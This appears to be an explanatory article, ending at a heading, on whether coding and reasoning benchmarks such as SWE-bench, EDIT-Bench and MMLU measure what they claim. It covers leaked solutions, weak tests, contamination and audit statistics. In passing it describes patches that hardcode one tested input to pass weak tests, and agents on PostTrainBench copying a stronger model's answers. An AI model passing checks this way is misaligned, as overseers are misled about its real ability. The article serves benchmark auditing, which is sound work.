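# Whether coding and reasoning benchmarks measure what they claim

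## What a benchmark score claims, and how an item can be passed without the skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Researchers grade every system's results by the same method and publish the share that each system got right. In coding benchmarks a language model writes or repairs programs, and in reasoning benchmarks it answers questions in mathematics, science or logic. The practice goes back to the late 1980s. After years of funding machine translation and machine vision research that had promised a great deal, DARPA, the US defence research agency, could not tell whether anyone had made progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), it responded by setting concrete problems with public data and scoring every team on data it had not seen.

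An *item* is one task or question in a benchmark, with its instructions and its way of being graded. The *grader* decides whether an answer passes, and can be hidden tests, an answer key, a script, a person or another language model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of an item that asks for the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer key accepts only 21. If $g_i$ is 1 when the grader passes item $i$ and 0 otherwise, the score on $n$ items is $(g_1 + \dots + g_n)/n$. A score of 80% literally means that one grader passed one system on four fifths of one list of items, but readers usually also conclude that the system can do the kind of thing the items are about.

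### From a score to a skill

The score supports that conclusion only together with some assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. The most modest inference is that the model would do about as well on new items of the same kind. This requires the usual statistical assumptions that the items are independent of the model (nobody trained it on them), that they are drawn independently from one population, and that there are enough of them. With 500 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

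A benchmark can meet all of these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Ten thousand new items would share the flaw of the first 500 if the same people wrote them in the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a procedure from educational testing for inferring a skill from performance on the items. The researcher states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

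Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a score reflects the *target skill*, the ability that a benchmark's developers or users say it measures. They disagree about what this requires. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, writing in 1955, defined a skill by its expected relations to other traits, so a reasoning score should rise with working memory and have little to do with emotional intelligence. Denny Borsboom holds that the skill must exist and must cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane require only that evidence justify how people use the score. Freiesleben sides with Cronbach and Meehl on language models. Researchers have so far traced only narrow mechanisms inside models, nothing as broad as reasoning, so Borsboom's condition lacks support, and Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what "reasoning" is.

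This disagreement matters less for someone auditing a benchmark, since a pass obtained without the skill counts against the score on any of these views. But checking how a score relates to other measures can miss such passes. If larger models both memorize more answers and repair more code, a score inflated by memorization will still rise and fall with the related measures, and the correlations will look fine, so an auditor has to examine the items themselves.

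### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two kinds of validity for a benchmark item. *Task validity* means that a solver can solve the item if and only if it has the target skill. *Outcome validity* means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the solver did the task. An item can have one without the other, as an invented example shows.

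Suppose a small Python library contains a `median` function that gives wrong answers for lists with an even number of entries. The solver receives a user's complaint and the source code and has to repair the function. The repair is graded by hidden tests. The target skill is finding and repairing a fault in unfamiliar code.

Suppose the hidden tests try only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, for which the right answer is 2.5. A solver adds a line that returns 2.5 for every list of four numbers, and the grader passes it even though the function is still broken. Outcome validity has failed, and the result is a *false pass*, an item counted as solved although the work is wrong or nobody did it. The task itself is sound, because repairing `median` still takes the skill.

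In another version of the item, the tests are thorough, but the user who complained also pasted in the corrected line. The solver copies it. The function works and the grader is right to pass it, but the solver didn't have to find the fault. Task validity has failed because the item contains a *shortcut*, a way to pass without using the target skill. Better tests would fix the earlier version of the item, but they wouldn't remove this shortcut.

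Finally, if the pasted line is removed and the thorough tests are kept, the item is sound. But a benchmark of 500 such items, published as a measure of "software engineering", would still lack construct validity, because no item tests designing a system or interpreting a vague request. Psychometricians call this construct underrepresentation. (The opposite fault, overrepresentation, arises when the score also depends on something unrelated to the skill, such as a fussy answer format.) It is more useful to judge each item against the narrow skill it was written for, and the headline against the wider standard. If items were judged against the headline, this one would lack task validity too, since nobody needs to be a software engineer to repair `median`. Construct validity can survive one bad item, since a single leaked answer among 500 changes the score by at most a fifth of a percentage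 point, but it may not survive the same leak in a third of the items.

### The parts of a SWE-bench item

Much of the evidence about coding benchmarks concerns SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). Its 2,294 items come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features there by opening an *issue*. A programmer who has a fix submits it as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Each item recreates the project's code as it was before such a fix.

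| Part of the item | Contents | Given to the model? | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Title and description of the issue, with comments written before work on the fix began | Yes | 195 words |
| Repository before the fix | The whole codebase as it stood when the programmer started | Yes | 3,010 files, 438,000 lines (tests excluded) |
| Gold patch | The human-written code change that resolved the issue | No | 33 lines in 1.7 files |
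| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests that fail before the gold patch and pass after it | No | 9 tests |
| Pass-to-pass tests | Tests that pass both before and after it | No | 51 tests |

The sizes are means, except the figure for pass-to-pass tests, which is a median. A *patch* is a file that lists lines to add and lines to remove. To make an item, Jimenez and colleagues took a merged pull request and separated its changes by file path. Changes to test files became the test patch, and the rest became the gold patch. They kept the item only if at least one test failed without the gold patch and passed with it. This process reduced about 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 items.

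A script applies the model's patch to the repository and runs both sets of tests, and the item counts as resolved if every test passes. The fail-to-pass tests are a proxy for whether the issue is fixed, and the pass-to-pass tests for whether anything else broke. Nobody compares the model's patch with the gold patch, so a different repair can pass. The score is the percentage of items resolved. In the original experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% when an ordinary search tool selected the files it saw.

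OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 items checked by software developers, includes a good example of a test that can be passed without a general fix. A user of sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The programmer who fixed it added a test line that checks whether `kernS` turns exactly this text into the right expression. The reviewers gave the item their best rating, and one wrote that the test would cover all possible solutions. Any correct repair would pass the added line, but so would a patch that only recognised this one string and returned the expected expression.

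### Four routes to a false reading

The simplest way to misread a score is to overestimate how hard the items are. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that about 90% of the items in the checked subset are fixes that would each take an experienced engineer under an hour. A model that passes them has done real work, but they think the benchmark tests whether AI can make simple edits to a codebase, which is much less than resolving GitHub issues in general.

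An item can also give its answer away through some surface feature. The best-known demonstration involved models much weaker than today's. It used natural language inference, a standard task in the 2010s in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. This is a *partial-input test*, which hides a necessary part of the item. The classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%,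 compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

The workers had fallen into habits. To contradict a sentence, they often added "no" or "nobody". To write something that followed from it, they made it vaguer, so that a dog became an animal. To write something merely possible, they tended to add a purpose. One worker, for example, turned a woman selling bamboo sticks into a woman selling them to help provide for her family. Gururangan and colleagues stress that no single item is wrong, and that the fault lies in how the wording is distributed across the three answers. The classifier's success doesn't prove that stronger models used the same cues, so they split the test sets by whether the classifier had answered correctly. One of the best models of the day scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the items that the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The drop suggests that the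 model relied heavily on the cues, although it still got most of the items without easy cues right. All these models had also been trained on sentences written by the same method, which gave them ample opportunity to learn the workers' habits.

Two years later, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". An image classifier that seemed to recognise cows failed when the cow stood on a beach, because it had relied on the grass. A pneumonia detector had picked up a metal token that marked which hospital an X-ray came from. The problem is older than computers. Rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze turned out to be smelling the paint. In the paper's own toy experiment, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of a picture and moons in the other two corners. A small network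 sorted new pictures with the same layout easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. Shape, size and position all predicted the answer in the original pictures, so no test drawn from the same source could have shown which of them the network used.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on the standard test but badly under changed conditions. Today's benchmarks require a wider definition that includes the pasted line in the `median` complaint, which involves no learned rule. Geirhos et al. also warn that a good result on a dataset does not show that the model has acquired the ability the dataset was built to test, and this applies under the wider definition too.

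The remaining two cases involve problems outside the question itself. In the first, the grader may accept wrong work. Tests check only what somebody thought to check, and Brand and Denain note that a patch can pass them all while introducing bugs elsewhere, so reported scores may be too high. In the second, the model may remember the solution. *Contamination*, the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data, breaks the assumption that the items are independent of the model. SWE-bench is built from public issues and gold patches, which exposes it to contamination. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing results on items from before that year with results on later ones, and found little difference for most models. But those models resolved fewer than 5% of the items, which left little room for a difference to show. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench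 Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the gold patch or the exact wording of the problem for at least some items.

### The opposite error

A *false failure* is an item counted as failed although the work meets the stated instructions. One SWE-bench item concerns scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether this is an oversight. The maintainers decided in discussion to phase the argument out, so the hidden test checks that the function issues a warning with exact wording, including version numbers. The issue does not mention a warning. A solver who makes `copy` work as the user expected fails the test, and OpenAI judged the item nearly impossible.

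The developers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI flagged 61.1% of the items they saw for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% for issue texts that left too much unspecified. These figures are high by design, because one serious complaint from any of three reviewers was enough to flag an item. The screening was also better suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions, which reviewers rated on a scale, than tests that accept wrong ones, which they could report only in an open comment field.

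Both errors occur in the same benchmark because they have the same cause. Programmers write tests to confirm one particular fix, in a project whose members already know what they agreed on. Such tests require specific details of that fix but check little else. For example, a test for the `median` item might call a helper function that the complaint never names, then try a single list. The test would reject a correct fix that lacks the helper but pass a fake one that includes it and returns the right answer for that one list.

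Grading errors do not reliably cancel out. Suppose a system completes 80 of 100 items correctly, but the grader rejects 10 of those and passes 10 of the 20 that the system got wrong. The score of 80% is correct, but a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. Another system that completes 90 items but gives its functions unusual names might score lower. Overly strict tests can also raise scores by rewarding memory instead of the ability to repair code. OpenAI found signs that models trained on an item were more likely to pass it, because they had learned the unstated details that its tests check.

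### How often benchmark authors make the case

If a score supports a claim about a skill only under further assumptions, the people who build benchmarks should defend those assumptions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how many do. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini discarded those that were plainly off topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

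One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper: what skill the benchmark was meant to measure, whether the paper defined it, where the items came from, how they were scored, and what the paper concluded. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the target skill, though 47.8% of the definitions were of contested notions such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the target skill. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so in the other papers a reader cannot easily tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

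These percentages call for some caution. Agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 5.7% of it, or about 25 papers, deals with code generation, compared with 18.5% for reasoning. Most importantly, the reviewers judged what was written about each benchmark, so a benchmark may have excellent items even if its paper never mentions validity, or a grader that accepts nonsensical answers even if its paper defends validity carefully.

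Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the skill and measure only that skill, for instance by testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format. They should choose items that represent the whole range of the task, acknowledge the limits of any material they reuse, and prepare for contamination, for example by holding some items back. They should also compare models with proper statistics, study the errors that models make, and argue openly that the benchmark measures what it is named for.

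Bean and colleagues try the list on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Its creators wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not be mistaken for reasoning errors. However, they held no problems back, and when other researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, scores dropped markedly, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful when people cite the same score as evidence of logical reasoning.

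## Reading the tasks against the claimed skill

When a benchmark is published without evidence that it measures the target skill, an outsider can gather some by reading the tasks. This takes time and enough expertise to do them, but no access to a model.

Before opening any item, the auditor writes down the target skill in words narrow enough that an item could fail to match them. "Finding and repairing a fault in an unfamiliar Python project, given a user's report" is narrow enough, but "software engineering" would match anything with code in it. The auditor then draws a random sample from the whole list, because the first 20 items in the file may all come from one project, and the ones people complain about online are probably unusual. The auditor solves each sampled item by hand or, if that would take too long, traces it, which means reading the instructions, the reference solution and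 the grader to work out what a solver must know and do to pass.

For each item, the auditor records the least work that would have been enough to solve it. In the `median` item, the complaint includes the corrected line, so the entry is "copy the line", even though a conscientious programmer would still have looked for the fault. The auditor also notes each item's programming language, kind of change and source, since these show what the benchmark leaves out. At the end, the auditor counts how many entries match the skill written down at the start.

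An auditor can also compare the tasks with their own work. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, quickly did this with DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks often cited to rank coding models. Two leading models got different results on 79 of the tasks. Only four of those were in Rust, the language in which Luu gives coding agents serious work, and one of the four vaguely resembled something Luu had done in the past year. Luu concluded that the ranking was meaningless for Luu's own work. Someone with a different job might find the same list useful.

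A benchmark can test the wrong skill even when each item looks fine on its own. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the researcher shash42 suggests checking for this by imagining a model trained on many similar items until it scores 90%, then asking what it still couldn't do. One example is PostTrainBench, which gives an AI agent ten hours on a single high-end chip, with web access, to improve small language models. People read its scores as progress towards automating AI research. But with so little computing power, the most promising strategy is to download worked answers from a stronger model and train the small one to imitate them, and the two best-scoring agents did this in most runs. An agent trained to 90% would be good at choosing whose answers to download, but it might be no help to a laboratory whose own model is already the strongest.

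Once people treat a benchmark score as a measure of progress, shash42 argues, developers and training methods will settle on the easiest way to raise it, which could be a shortcut that models didn't use at first. Some researchers say a shortcut does no harm as long as current models don't use it, which may be true when the benchmark is released.

### What SWE-bench Verified asks of a solver

In June 2025 Brand and Denain published a reading of this kind for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. They examined SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's screeners had estimated how long each of its 500 repairs would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase: under 15 minutes for 39% of them, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, one to four hours for 8%, and more than four hours for only three repairs.

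The gold patches fit these guesses. They change 5 lines on average in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the band from one to four hours. In one sympy item, even a newcomer can follow the complaint, the user proposes a solution, and the gold patch changes five lines. Of the 500 items, 87% are bug fixes, 9% ask for a new feature and 4% ask for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Nearly half the items come from Django, a framework for building websites, and five projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

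The result also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes its commands to the codebase. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

Brand and Denain conclude that a system near the top of the scale can repair small and medium faults in Python projects without help if someone has described the fault clearly. It might still be unable to design a system or interpret a vague request. It might also do worse on a company's private code, since the models have almost certainly seen Django and sympy in training.

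The time estimates may be too low. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid engineers to do six of the items. Four had been estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two had been estimated at one to four hours, and both took between two and three hours. The screeners had imagined an engineer with a few hours' experience of the codebase, so part of the gap is probably the time a newcomer needs to find the right file. Six items are too few to correct the estimates for the other 494. The results are still a reason not to read "under 15 minutes" as "trivial for anyone", though they don't change the kind of work the items contain.

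### Why small bugs dominate

The benchmark consists of small bugs as a side effect of the collection method. Every item needs a written issue, a merged change and a test that came with it. A bug with a clear symptom easily meets these requirements, because the programmer reproduces the symptom in a test, fixes the fault and submits both. A redesign that takes months of discussion and a dozen separate changes has no single issue to use as instructions and no single test to grade the result.

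The screening then skewed the set further. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen items and removed those with unclear descriptions or badly scoped tests, leaving the 500. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) gives time estimates for both the reviewed items and the final 500. Dividing the final figure for each time band by the original one shows how likely an item in that band was to survive.

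| Estimated time to fix | Share of the 1,699 reviewed | Share of the 500 kept | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | about 47% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | about 29% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | about 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% | about 6% |

Quick fixes were more than seven times as likely to pass the screening as tasks that would take over four hours. The screeners stated no preference for easy tasks, but a long task leaves more decisions open, so its description is more likely to seem incomplete and its tests are more likely to accept only one programmer's choices. Removing unfair tasks therefore also removed many of the hard ones, so scores on the full and screened sets are based on different mixes of tasks.

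### When the report contains the answer

The suggested fix in the sympy item is part of a larger dispute. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied patches that GPT-4 produced using SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model browse and edit a codebase. This pairing led the open-source entries on the full SWE-bench at the time, resolving 286 of the 2,294 items (12.47%). For 251 of these, the researchers confirmed from the logs that every test had passed. Three developers independently compared each of these 251 patches with the gold patch and the issue, then settled disagreements by discussion.

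They found that in 32.67% of the cases the issue had given the solution away, and that in another 31.08% the tests were too weak to reject a bad patch. Discarding both groups left 91 patches and a score of 3.97%. The thesis version of *SWE-Bench+*, deposited at York University in Canada, revises the counts and arrives at 4.58%:

| What the readers found | Patches (of 251) | Share | Fault they assigned |
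|---|---|---|---|
| Issue states the full solution | 57 | 22.7% | Leaked solution |
| Issue hints at the solution | 27 | 10.8% | Leaked solution |
| Patch is incomplete | 33 | 13.1% | Weak tests |
| Patch is incorrect | 19 | 7.6% | Weak tests |
| Patch changes other files or functions than the gold patch | 10 | 4.0% | Weak tests |
| No problem found | 105 | 41.8% | None |

One sympy issue contained the exact code of the fix. A Django issue, about password-reset links that stayed valid after a user changed email address, named the function to change and what to add to it. The screening for SWE-bench Verified did not address such cases. SWE-agent passed 112 items on that subset, but the thesis classifies 43 of those passes as leaks and 19 as the result of weak tests. Excluding them would reduce the score from 22.4% to 10%.

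The claim has lasted. In August 2026 *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) still cited the study, along with another, for the finding that resolution rates fall by more than half after filtering. But the size of the fall owes a good deal to how the researchers counted. The starting score of 12.47% includes the 35 patches that nobody read, while the final 3.97% leaves them out. Without them the score starts at 10.9%. (The paper also gives a filtered score of 5.49%, which is what results from keeping all 35 as sound.)

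The calculation also counts every leaked item as a failure, though the model might have solved some of them unaided. Aleithan tested this directly in the thesis, using GPT-4o with another scaffold, AutoCodeRover. She took 64 resolved items whose issues contained a solution or a hint, deleted that text and ran the system again. It still resolved 39. Some of the 25 failures may be due to chance, since a model can fail on a second attempt at a problem it solved once. Even if the deletions caused all 25, the system needed the deleted text for only about two in five of the items.

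Some of the readers' verdicts are wrong. In one item, Django needed a way to iterate over an ordered set in reverse. The gold patch reverses a Python dictionary, and the model's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. The readers classed the model's patch as incorrect because they thought the outputs would differ, but iterating over a Python dictionary yields its keys, so the two patches do the same thing. The readers called another patch incomplete because it lacked some error handling, but that code was already in the file and showed up as a change in the gold patch only because it had been indented. A repair in a different file from the gold patch is not a mistake in itself, since SWE-bench accepts any change that fixes the fault. An auditor who calls a patch wrong should produce an input on which it gives the wrong output.

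The count of leaked solutions is also questionable because the readers included solutions that appeared in the comments under an issue. The original SWE-bench paper describes early comments as part of the issue text, but the released dataset stores them in a separate field, which the public leaderboard's rules forbid entrants to use. A model that followed the rules would not have seen a solution that appeared only in the comments.

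Brand and Denain reject the word "leak". People who report bugs in open-source software often propose a fix, and many projects' bug report forms ask for one. Brand and Denain therefore see a suggested fix as a normal part of the work, and think deleting it would make the benchmark less realistic. But Aleithan and colleagues hold that a model that copies a solution has not shown it can solve the problem.

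They disagree because they have different skills in mind. If the skill is handling the reports that maintainers really receive, it includes judging users' suggestions, which are not always right. (The merged repair in Brand and Denain's sympy example differed slightly from the proposal.) But a correct suggestion lets a model skip the work being tested if the skill is finding a fault and devising a repair. SWE-bench was built to test whether models can resolve real GitHub issues, and for that purpose Brand and Denain have the better argument. Their argument does not support citing the same score as evidence that a model can diagnose faults. A reader who has recorded which issues contain a working fix can report the two groups separately and let others choose which skill to consider.

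Weak tests are a fault on either view, and the evidence that they exist goes beyond the verdicts of three readers and is stronger. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the previously accepted patches from 30 leading systems.

Aleithan and colleagues also collected issues written after the models' training data ended. Every system did worse on these, and the best, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, resolved 3.83% of them. The new issues may have been harder, so memorization alone may not explain the drop.

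### Two code-editing benchmarks

Other benchmarks besides SWE-bench also cover only a small part of the work their names suggest. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) studied instructed code editing, in which a developer points to existing code and asks for a change in ordinary language. Among about 180 benchmarks, they found only two that test this with human-written instructions and automatic tests, and they audited all 213 problems in those two. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the problems by type of edit and field of programming, then compared the results with records of real use.

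| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 105 | 108 |
| Origin | Written by eight programmers | Requests from users of a code-editor extension |
| Share in Python | 100% | 89.8% |
| Most common field (share in real use) | Algorithms, 68.6% (18%) | AI and machine learning, 36.1% (7%) |
| Web backends and user interfaces (46% in real use) | 0% | 24.1% |
| Median number of tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
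| Median share of the file's code that the tests run | 100% | 40% |
| Problems that share a codebase with another | 6 | 31 |

Neither benchmark contains TypeScript, the most-used language on GitHub. They also have no tasks that involve documentation, build settings, automated checks or routine upkeep, although these make up 31.4% of human-written pull requests. The comparison is rough, because the figures for fields of programming describe code that an assistant autocompleted, and developers may ask for edits in different fields. That could explain part of the mismatch in EDIT-Bench, whose problems came from real users, but it is much less likely to explain why CanItEdit has no web development.

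The coverage figure for EDIT-Bench is low partly because it includes code that the edit did not change. *Coverage* is the share of a program's statements that run during the tests. EDIT-Bench publishes no reference solutions, so Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur regenerated solutions from models that had passed, and got 91 of them to run. Median coverage rises to 85.7% when only the changed lines are counted, but 39 of the 91 problems stay below 75%. In 35 of the 39, the test authors had a reason, such as a test that inspects the program's text instead of running it. The other four test suites were inadequate. One problem asks for squares whose colour changes and for a check that keeps them on the canvas. The colour test checks for a setting that the original code already had, and no test moves a square to the edge.

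Even when a test has low coverage for a good reason, it may check only what the solver added. In another problem, the solver must add dropout layers, a standard component of neural networks, and the tests count them. A model that adds the layers but also alters an unrelated part of the network still passes. AI editing tools often make unrequested changes like this, and 59% of the low-coverage test suites would miss them.

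In the published results, all 40 models failed the same 15 EDIT-Bench problems. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined the attempts of the 12 best models and attributed 11 of the 15 to faults in the benchmark. They describe eight of the 11 individually. One test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, and seven models failed because they correctly answered that it doesn't. In another problem, the test environment never copies a file that the program needs. A third problem's instruction is in Chinese and includes a word that can mean either "function" or "functionality". All 12 models added the behaviour to the existing code, but the tests required a separate function.

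If those 11 problems are impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would score 97 out of 108, or just under 90%. The remaining four show real limits in the models' ability. One of them required fixing 84 violations of Python's style rules. The best attempt fixed 83 and missed the last by deleting every blank line at the end of the file instead of leaving one line break.

### How many items to read

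Reading is slow, so auditors usually read a sample and estimate the rest. Brand and Denain sampled from the hardest part of SWE-bench Verified, the 85 of its 500 items that none of five leading systems had solved. They read 40 of these, looking for unclear issues and overly strict tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark.

A different 40 might have contained 11 invalid items, or 17. For a random sample of $n$ items from a group of $N$, with a share $p$ found invalid, the standard error is

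$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

The second factor shrinks the standard error when the sample covers much of the group, as it does here. With $p = 0.35$, $n = 40$ and $N = 85$, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 24% to 46%. That is 21 to 39 invalid items among the 85, or roughly 4% to 8% of the benchmark.

This interval accounts only for sampling error, and only if the 40 items were chosen at random. The 6% also assumes that all 415 items solved by at least one system are sound. Brand and Denain relaxed this assumption by applying the same 35% to items that only one or two of the five systems had solved, which gave 10%, and they settled on a range of 5% to 10%. They judged items strictly to get an upper limit. For instance, they counted an item as invalid because the issue complained about negative hours and the tests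 also checked negative minutes. But this strictness can't make up for faults in items they didn't read. All five systems would solve an item whose test accepts anything, so it would never enter the calculation. Later audits of the benchmark, including OpenAI's, found larger figures, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now has the label "Flawed" above the old estimate.

Sampling from the hardest items did save work. If 6% of the 500 items are invalid, 40 drawn from the whole benchmark would contain two or three on average, and about one such sample in twelve would contain none. Finding none is weak evidence that none exist. If a share $p$ of items is flawed, the chance that $n$ random items are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives the largest share that the result leaves reasonably open:

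$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An auditor who reads 40 randomly chosen items and finds no flaw can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7.5% of the benchmark's items are flawed. In a benchmark of 500, as many as 37 could still be flawed. A clean sample of 100 lowers the limit to 3%, and it takes 300 to reach 1%. These limits assume that the items are independent. Eleven EDIT-Bench problems use the same program to load a set of photographs, so an auditor who reads all 11 is no more likely to find a defect in that program than one who reads a single problem.

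Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine such trials, advises them to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. The warning applies to benchmarks too, because the formula assumes that a reader recognises every flaw. If readers catch only a fraction $d$ of the flaws they meet, the limit becomes $3/(nd)$, so a reader who catches half of them needs 200 clean items instead of 100 to support the same limit. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, missed the weakness of the `kernS` test. Some faults don't show in an item's text, so someone who only reads the item could easily pass it as sound. Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 items out of its own runs because they don't work reliably on its machines. Typically, a test needs network access or a project needs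 incompatible versions of other software.

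## Hiding the question: can multiple-choice items be answered from the options alone?

Someone who reads multiple-choice items one at a time will probably miss a cue that shows only across hundreds of them, such as the right option tending to be the longest. An auditor can find such cues by hiding the question and having a model answer from the options alone. Gururangan and colleagues ran the same kind of partial-input test on sentence pairs. The test requires only the items, the answer key and a model.

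### Running the test

The auditor removes the question and any accompanying passage or image from each item, gives the model only the lettered options, and asks it to choose the one most likely to be correct. The auditor then scores the model's choices against the answer key and compares its accuracy with two baselines. One is chance, which is $1/k$ for items with $k$ options. The other is the accuracy from always choosing the letter that is most often correct.

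Raw accuracies are hard to compare when benchmarks have different numbers of options. Suppose a model can pick out the right option in a share $s$ of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = s + (1-s)/k$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{ka - 1}{k - 1}.$$

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) uses this formula to put benchmarks on a common scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. A model that scores 41% on items with ten options gets $(10 \times 0.41 - 1)/9$, or about 0.34. With four options, the same 41% would give about 0.21.

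Neither baseline accounts for a model's tendency to favor certain answer positions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the options-only test on four-option items from Ukraine's examination for judges. On a set of 8,128 items, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, clearly above the 25% expected by chance. But it chose A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the items. To calculate the score that such a preference alone would produce, Ovcharov multiplies the share of times the model picks each position by the share of items with the right answer there, then adds the four products. For Llama this comes to 28.7%, leaving only half a percentage point that could have come from reading the options.

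A stricter check places the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 1, even if it favors some positions. For example, a model that always picks A scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. On 400 items, the four accuracies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 added up to 2.01.

### The first results with language models

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, started this line of work for language models that had no special training on the options. They tested four open models, LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2, on three benchmarks. ARC contains grade-school science questions, MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples.

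Given only the options, models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer position in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. LLaMA-2 had the largest lead, 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed many of the correct answers.

The researchers then tested three explanations, starting with memorization. They showed the models the question but made the options useless, by printing the right answer four times, leaving all four blank or omitting them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the baseline, so they probably hadn't memorized the letters. They could still have seen the right answer's wording in training and recognized it among the options.

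The researchers tested whether cues in single options were enough by having the models judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they were comparing options, like a student who notices one even number among three odd ones. On HellaSwag, however, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

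Finally, the researchers had the models guess the missing question and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing an option directly. Substituting an unrelated question usually lowered accuracy, so the guessed questions contained useful information. The researchers read 50 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 had reached the right answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 42% of those 43 guesses had the same meaning as the original question, so in some cases the model had inferred what the item was about.

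### Training a model to find the cues

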